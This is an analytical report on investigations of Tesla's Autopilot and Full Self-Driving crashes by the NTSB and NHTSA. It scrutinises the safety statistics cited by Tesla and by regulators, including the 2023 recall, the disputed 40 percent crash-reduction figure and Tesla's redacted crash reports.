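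In October 2021 Sumwalt's successor, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla again. Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate* reports that she complained the company had never officially responded. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still lists the request for better driver monitoring and does not mark it as closed. A related recommendation, H-17-43, closed in September 2024. It is unclear whether the Board has since changed its view of Tesla's position.

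Niedermeyer told Current Affairs that Tesla "simply ignored" the recommendations. He is right that Tesla did not respond to them, but the company did tighten its checks on drivers. It shortened the hands-off intervals at higher speeds, and by 2019 it had cut the ten-minute allowance in slow traffic to two minutes. In 2021 it began using the cabin camera in newer cars to watch drivers. Still, Tesla plainly knew how to build a stricter check. Insurance Journal reports that in Europe, where regulators restricted Autopilot, Tesla warned drivers within 15 seconds of their taking their hands off the wheel. Sumwalt said that elsewhere the company had allowed up to three minutes under certain conditions.

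### NHTSA's investigation and the 2023 recall

NHTSA opened its own investigation in August 2021, 18 months after the Board asked for one. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (NHTSA, 2021) lists 11 crashes at emergency scenes since January 2018, including those in Culver City and Cloverdale. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked with flashing lights, flares or cones. In every case, either Autopilot or cruise control was on as the car approached the scene.

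A year later NHTSA had 16 such crashes to study, and *Autopilot &amp; First Responder Scenes* (2022) contains the best evidence against the torque check. All 16 took place on controlled-access highways, so limits on road type would not have prevented any of them. Where video existed, the lit-up emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, every driver had passed the check by having their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before the crash. Nine of the 11 cars had given no attention warning until the last minute before impact.

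The investigation then widened to other kinds of crash. By the time it closed in April 2024, NHTSA had reviewed 956 reports and excluded 489 because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not involved. In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. In another 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions, and in 111 it did so after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer.

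The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives timings for 109 of the crashes. The hazard was in view for at least five seconds in 59 of these, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of those 59. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked in the last second or not at all. These counts show what the failures had in common, but they don't measure how often Autopilot crashes per mile.

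NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for pairing weak checks on the driver with a system that would do so much. Rival systems let the driver adjust the steering and resumed afterwards, but Autosteer resisted the driver and then switched itself off, which the agency thought could discourage people from taking part in the driving. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and said this gap led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

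Tesla had recalled all 2,031,220 of the cars on 12 December 2023, conceding in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy left Autopilot in place but updated its software with stronger warnings and extra checks when a driver engaged Autosteer or used it off controlled-access highways. Teslarati adds that drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were attentive would lose the use of Autosteer. Niedermeyer had suggested in 2022 that regulators might recall Autopilot, and thought that Tesla's business would collapse if it lost its automated driving features.

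On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened a review of whether the update was enough, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), citing 20 crashes and its own preliminary tests of updated cars. Part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars as updated, or 98.8 percent of those recalled, but this figure doesn't show whether drivers pay more attention. NHTSA appears not to have closed the review by December 2026.

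### The MIT study of "functional vigilance"

In April 2019 Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released a study that pointed the other way. They had fitted Tesla owners' cars with cameras to measure "functional vigilance", meaning whether drivers noticed trouble in time and chose sensibly when to take over. According to *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, they examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations" among them. A reader's summary in Slashdot's *MIT Study*, which gives a slightly lower count, says that drivers anticipated the problem in about 91 percent of cases and that none responded late or missed it. The researchers concluded that drivers did not appear to trust Autopilot too much.

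Musk promoted the result, and Niedermeyer attacked it in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*. He disclosed that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter and that he had not given Fridman space to respond. He objected mainly to the sample. The researchers had recruited owners partly through Tesla forums, where many people were fans and some held the company's shares, and such drivers might behave unusually well on camera. He also complained that MIT had screened and trained some participants. That matters less, because those people drove MIT-owned cars of other makes, while the Teslas belonged to their drivers.

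Niedermeyer's better point came from the researchers' own caveat that drivers might stay alert because Autopilot made frequent mistakes. If so, a more reliable Autopilot could make drivers less attentive. Musk had said that serious accidents almost always involved experienced users who had become complacent.

The sampling also has a problem that Niedermeyer did not raise. The researchers started from moments when Autopilot disengaged, so they were bound to miss drivers who looked away for ten seconds without incident. And the owners had driven roughly 112,500 miles on Autopilot without a crash, far too few to reveal a lapse that kills someone once in many millions of miles.

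Niedermeyer argued that the study neglected the NTSB's findings on Brown's death, and he thought similar factors had probably contributed when other inattentive drivers let Autopilot hit stationary objects. The crash data that NHTSA later published support him on this. He misdescribed the Board's finding as the "lack" of a driver monitoring system, when Brown's car had one that worked badly. Other MIT researchers later used data from the same project to study where drivers looked, which is closer to the NTSB's concern than the timing of takeovers. Electrek reports that they found a noticeable fall in attention with Autopilot on.

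### The house in Katy, Texas

Better driver monitoring might not have prevented a more recent death. On 19 June 2026, a 2025 Model 3 drove straight through a T-junction on a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and into a brick house, killing Martha Avila, who was 76. The driver, Michael David Butler, told police that the self-driving software was on. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirms that he had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), not Autopilot, and adds that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was doing more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

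Tesla's head of artificial intelligence, Ashok Elluswamy, had already published much the same account. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes his post on X, in which he gave the speed as 73 mph and said the driver kept his foot on the pedal even after the crash. This time the investigators' data supported the company's account. The NTSB's July report still named Tesla as a party to the investigation.

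Fortune (2026) took the findings to suggest that the software was not to blame, and *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (Global News, 2026) reports that the authorities have charged Butler with manslaughter. The evidence points towards the driver, but the NTSB has not yet issued a finding of probable cause, and its preliminary report does not explain why he floored the accelerator.

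## The safety statistics Tesla cited after the crashes

On 30 June 2016, the day after it learned that NHTSA was looking into Joshua Brown's death, Tesla published a statement called "A Tragic Loss", which CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016) reproduces. Tesla said that this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles of driving with Autopilot on, and that across all vehicles in the United States, someone died every 94 million miles. Musk claimed that road deaths would halve if everyone had Autopilot.

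### One death in 130 million miles

In The Daily Beast that July, Niedermeyer explained why the two figures were not comparable. The national figure covers every kind of road, while Autopilot was meant only for divided freeways, where there are no cyclists or pedestrians. Alain Kornhauser, an engineering professor at Princeton, said that such a comparison "has no meaning". (Brown's own crash shows that not all the Autopilot miles were on freeways, but most probably were.)

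The vehicles being compared also differed. Teslas were about two years old on average, while the average American vehicle was 11.5 years old. Niedermeyer cited insurance-industry data showing that 2004 models, when new, had 79 deaths per million vehicles a year, compared with 28 for 2011 models. The cheapest Model S cost $66,000, nearly twice the price of an average new car, and expensive cars tend to have more safety equipment. The national figure also included motorcycles.

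He then passed on a correction from the analyst Sam Abuelsamid, who counted only deaths of people inside vehicles and found one every 135.8 million miles in the United States. This comparison is fairer because Brown was inside his vehicle, and it makes Tesla's figure of 130 million miles slightly worse than the national one instead of better. But the difference is not meaningful, because one death is too few to establish a rate.

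One death is too few to estimate Autopilot's fatality rate precisely. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare and independent events, a true rate of one death per 23 million miles would produce an average of 5.6 deaths over 130 million miles, with a 2.5 percent chance of one or none. If the true rate were one per 5 billion miles, the chance of at least one death over the same distance would also be 2.5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs between those two rates, so Tesla's figure was compatible with Autopilot being four times as deadly as average American driving or more than 50 times safer.

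Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, did a similar calculation in a blog post, *How Safe Is Tesla Autopilot* (2016). He estimated only the worst plausible death rate, and concluded that Tesla had demonstrated one death per 27.4 million miles or better. To show with 95 percent confidence that Autopilot at least matched the figure of one death per 94 million miles, Tesla would need 446 million miles with no second death. That calculation assumed roughly the same software throughout, and Tesla was about to change the software substantially.

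Niedermeyer also complained that there was too little data, but he got the arithmetic wrong. Before Brown's crash, Musk had claimed, based on 47 million miles of driving, that cars with Autopilot went twice as far between airbag deployments. Niedermeyer called that mileage "less than 0.00001 percent" of the 3 trillion miles Americans drove in 2014. It is about 0.0016 percent, more than 150 times as much. The percentage was a poor test anyway, since the precision of a crash rate depends on the number of crashes in the sample. The 47 million miles probably included dozens of airbag deployments, which made Musk's earlier claim more statistically precise than the one about deaths, but did not make the comparison any fairer.

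After Walter Huang's death in 2018, Tesla cited new figures of one death per 320 million miles in its cars and one per 86 million in all American vehicles. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *Tesla's Fatal Crash* (2018), pointed out that Tesla was now counting every mile driven by cars with Autopilot hardware, whether or not Autopilot was on. He used federal records and a guess at mileage to estimate that all Teslas had about one death per 150 million miles in 2016. He was not surprised that Teslas did better than a national fleet that included motorcycles and old cars with bald tyres.

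### NHTSA's 40 percent and automatic emergency braking

When NHTSA closed its inquiry into Brown's crash on 19 January 2017, it wrote that "the Tesla vehicles crash rate dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". NHTSA had compared the rate of airbag deployments before and after each car received Autosteer, and found that it fell from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles. In a footnote, NHTSA said that the rates covered all driving and were "not limited to actual Autopilot use". Musk tweeted the sentence about the 40 percent drop the same day. Tesla cited it again after Huang's death, as a government finding that Autopilot reduced crashes.

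Smith showed how effective Autosteer would have had to be to cause a 40 percent fall in the crash rate. If drivers had Autopilot on for half their miles, the rate would have had to fall 80 percent while it was on. About a fifth of crashed vehicles are hit from behind, which Autopilot can rarely prevent, so it would have had to prevent nearly all other crashes.

In Daily Kanban in March 2017, Niedermeyer had argued that automatic emergency braking (AEB) was a much more likely explanation for NHTSA's 40 percent figure than Autosteer. Tesla added AEB to its cars in March 2015, seven months before Autosteer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, had found that AEB combined with a collision warning cut one type of crash by 39 percent, and crashes of that type with injuries by 42 percent. The warning alone made little difference. Niedermeyer thought these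 results were too close to NHTSA's figure to ignore.

The match is mostly a coincidence. The institute's percentages apply to "rear-end striking" crashes, in which the equipped car runs into the back of another vehicle. NHTSA had counted every crash that set off an airbag, including those in which a Tesla left the road or another car hit its side. If a third of airbag crashes were rear-end striking crashes, a 40 percent cut in those would reduce the total by about 13 percent. Some of the miles before Autosteer were also driven after March 2015, when the cars already had AEB, so AEB could explain even less of the difference between the two periods. Niedermeyer quoted the institute's wording correctly, but his conclusion ignored the restriction to rear-end striking crashes.

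He was right, though, that NHTSA had not separated the two systems. AEB was standard on Teslas with and without Autopilot, so the agency could have compared the cars that had Autopilot with Teslas of the same age whose owners had never bought it. But it had asked Tesla for data only on cars with Autopilot.

In May 2018 NHTSA backed away from the claim, calling the calculation a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology" (Insurance Journal, 2018). NHTSA had wanted to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, which might have justified further investigation. A rough figure was reasonable for that purpose, but NHTSA's original sentence did not indicate the purpose, and Tesla had been quoting that sentence for 16 months.

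### The missing miles

Randy Whitfield, who runs Quality Control Systems, a small statistics company in Maryland, asked NHTSA for the underlying data in February 2017 and had to sue to get it. Niedermeyer first reported on his reanalysis two years later. His company's full paper, *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), shows that the fall in crashes depended on how NHTSA had treated missing mileage.

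NHTSA had asked for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla instead supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the next one after it. The two readings matched, giving the exact mileage at installation, for only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars. For the others, NHTSA counted the miles it could clearly place before or after installation and left out the rest, but still counted the crashes.

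| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Airbag deployments before | Miles counted before | Airbag deployments after | Miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only the later one | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |
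| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 million | 192 | 235.9 million |

The 14,260 cars with only a later reading had 15 airbag deployments before Autosteer and, in NHTSA's calculation, no miles at all.

For example, suppose Autosteer makes no difference to the crash rate in two groups of cars. Each group has 10 crashes in the 10 million miles before installation and 10 in the 10 million miles after, a steady rate of one per million. If the second group's earlier mileage is missing but its crashes are still counted, the calculation gives 20 crashes in 10 million miles before installation, or two per million, and 20 crashes in 20 million miles after it, or one per million. The crash rate appears to halve, although it was the same before and after installation.

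The cars with a gap between their mileage readings caused a larger problem. They had driven roughly 59 million miles in the gap, almost as many as NHTSA had counted before installation for the entire fleet. NHTSA's method would give anything from a fall of about 51 percent in the crash rate, if all those miles came after installation, to a rise of about 17 percent, if they all came before it. There is not enough data to determine where in that range the true change lies.

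Among the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, airbag deployments rose by 59 percent after Autosteer arrived, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This does not prove that Autosteer caused crashes. The cars were a nonrandom 13 percent of the fleet, and the rise is based on 96 deployments. The data excluded any car wrecked before it could receive Autosteer, which would make the earlier period look safer than it was. The data also did not show whether Autosteer was on. In Whitfield's statistical model, cars that had covered more miles were less likely to have had an airbag deployment, although more driving should mean more crashes. He wrote that he could not judge whether the data were trustworthy.

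Quality Control Systems also cites insurance records that suggest a modest benefit. The Highway Loss Data Institute found 13 percent fewer collision claims for Model S cars with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in injury claims.

Niedermeyer reported the 59 percent rise with most of these cautions and said the small sample was hardly definitive. He called the 40 percent claim "debunked", which was fair in the sense that NHTSA's data could not support it.

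Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit* printed Tesla's reply that Whitfield had "dismissed the data from all but 5,714 vehicles". Tesla added that his analysis covered about 0.5 percent of the miles its cars had driven by then, and that its own newer figures, from roughly two billion miles, showed fewer accidents with Autopilot on. Whitfield answered, "We dismissed nothing," and he was plainly right. He had accounted for all 43,781 cars, group by group, and had put the data online for anyone to check. The complaint about old mileage applied equally to the NHTSA figure that Tesla had been citing, and Tesla did not explain the 15 deployments in zero miles.

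### Incompetence, collusion or overwork

In 2017 Niedermeyer saw only two possible explanations for NHTSA's failure to account for AEB. Either its officials did not know the research, which would be "deep incompetence", or they had left it out to go easy on Tesla. In 2019 he asked whether the agency had been "simply incompetent" or had "actually colluded with Tesla to present misleading data". He offered no evidence of collusion beyond the error itself and the secrecy around it.

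Smith took a milder view of the same reanalysis, telling Insurance Journal (2019) that the affair was "not scandalous". He said NHTSA was "overworked, overwhelmed" and had done a back-of-the-envelope calculation that became more important than anyone had intended.

The lawsuit supports Smith's account of how NHTSA produced the number. The agency had argued that releasing its method would expose confidential deliberations. Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims* quotes Judge Dabney Friedrich's conclusion that the investigator had performed "a straightforward mathematical calculation", dividing airbag deployments by miles. Some of the mistakes were too clumsy to look deliberate. For 11 cars with no final odometer reading, NHTSA subtracted the installation mileage from zero and so counted negative miles after Autosteer was installed, which made Tesla's result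 very slightly worse.

Overwork is a weaker explanation for what NHTSA did next. The agency took 641 days to release the data and spent most of that time in court, arguing that disclosure would cause Tesla competitive harm. Tesla's director of field performance engineering filed a supporting declaration, but it did not persuade the judge. Niedermeyer was right to ask why the agency had worried more about Tesla's competitors than about the public. But Safety Research & Strategies, a critic of NHTSA that often works with Whitfield, complains that the agency hands out such exemptions from disclosure "like after-dinner mints". If so, NHTSA was treating Tesla as it generally treats carmakers, rather than favouring it.

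### Tesla's safety claims in 2026

By then Tesla was publishing its own crash rates. For the last quarter of 2018 it reported one crash per 2.9 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.6 million without it. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), which the company first posted on X the day before the December 2023 recall, gave a wider gap, with one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.40 million without it. Tesla also called Autopilot about ten times safer than the US average. Niedermeyer's objection about road type still applied, because drivers used Autopilot mainly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

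Tesla has since made similar safety claims about Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In July 2025 its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said that a car using it was "10x safer". A Reuters investigation, reprinted by Carrier Management (2026), found that Tesla counted its own crashes only when an airbag deployed but counted other vehicles' crashes whenever one needed a tow truck, which takes a much milder impact. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters, counting only airbag crashes for Teslas and other vehicles alike, the advantage fell from tenfold to about threefold.

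Benedetti did not accept the remaining threefold advantage as real either. The average Tesla was 4.1 years old, while the average American vehicle was 12.8. Niedermeyer had raised the same objection in 2016. Koopman likened Tesla's comparison to boasting that a jet is faster than a Second World War bomber. Tesla also counted a crash against the system only if the system had been on within the five seconds before the crash, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions.

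Tesla defends its method on its website, saying that the federal tow-away data are the closest match to its own "major collisions" because the main alternative consists largely of minor crashes. It concedes that its assumptions may skew the national average up or down, and says that the "most direct and statistically valid comparison" is with Teslas that people drive themselves.

Comparing Full Self-Driving with manually driven Teslas is much better than comparing it with the national average, and much less flattering. Teslarati (2026) reports Tesla's figures as one major collision per 5.3 million miles with Full Self-Driving on, and one per 2.2 million in Teslas driven manually with active safety systems, such as automatic emergency braking. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the national average from the same release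 as one per 660,000 miles. Full Self-Driving therefore goes eight times as far between major collisions as the national average, but 2.4 times as far as the manually driven Teslas.

Comparing Teslas with Teslas removes most of the difference in age and price. Tesla's *Article 39*, its evidence for exemption requests to regulators, also separates the results by class of road and still finds 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions. This partly answers the objection about road type, but it doesn't account for drivers who switch the system off when traffic becomes difficult, since any crash they then have counts as manual driving. A human supervised every mile in the sample, so the figures cannot show how safely the car would drive alone.

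Tesla's headline safety claim has kept growing. By November it had reached nine times fewer major collisions, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post hostile to Tesla.

### The redacted crash reports

Outsiders cannot check these claims because Tesla does not publish the data behind them. Since 2021 NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact, but not how many miles the systems drive. After Brown's death, the NTSB had asked for mileage reporting. Without it, outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 reported Tesla crashes in July 2026, the most in any month, four of them fatal. But Tesla owners were also driving far more miles with the systems on, so the record is weak evidence that the cars had become more dangerous.

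The individual reports could still show how the systems fail if the public could read them. According to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of all such reports and redacts the crash description in 99.9 percent of its own as confidential business information. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. Tesla also withholds the software version and whether the car was on a road the system was designed for. The road information would help show how often drivers still use Tesla's systems on other roads, which the NTSB said in 2017 should not be possible.

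Lambert has been matching the redacted reports to local news by place, time and vehicle. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two of the matches. In October 2025 a Model 3 stopped in a live lane of Interstate 4 in Florida, and another did the same on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. Other vehicles hit both cars from behind, killing both Tesla drivers. Tesla's reports confirm that a driver-assistance system was on and the cars were stationary, but the redactions hide why they had stopped. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, added more cases in November. There is no known article by Niedermeyer on any of these crashes.

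In June 2026 two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, addressed both the statistics and the secrecy in a letter to NHTSA, which Markey's office (2026) published. They repeated the Reuters criticisms and added that Tesla may never count a crash violent enough to destroy a car's communications. Whitfield had raised the same doubt about the airbag data in 2019. The senators asked NHTSA to make companies disclose mileage, road type and the method behind any public safety claim.

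The senators also asked why NHTSA lets Tesla redact its reports, given that the agency's chief counsel rules on confidentiality claims. They wanted answers by early July. NHTSA had already referred Reuters' questions about Tesla's safety claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. The FTC declined to comment. Kirkham (2026) reported in *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data* that Tesla had not responded to requests for comment and that NHTSA was reviewing the letter.
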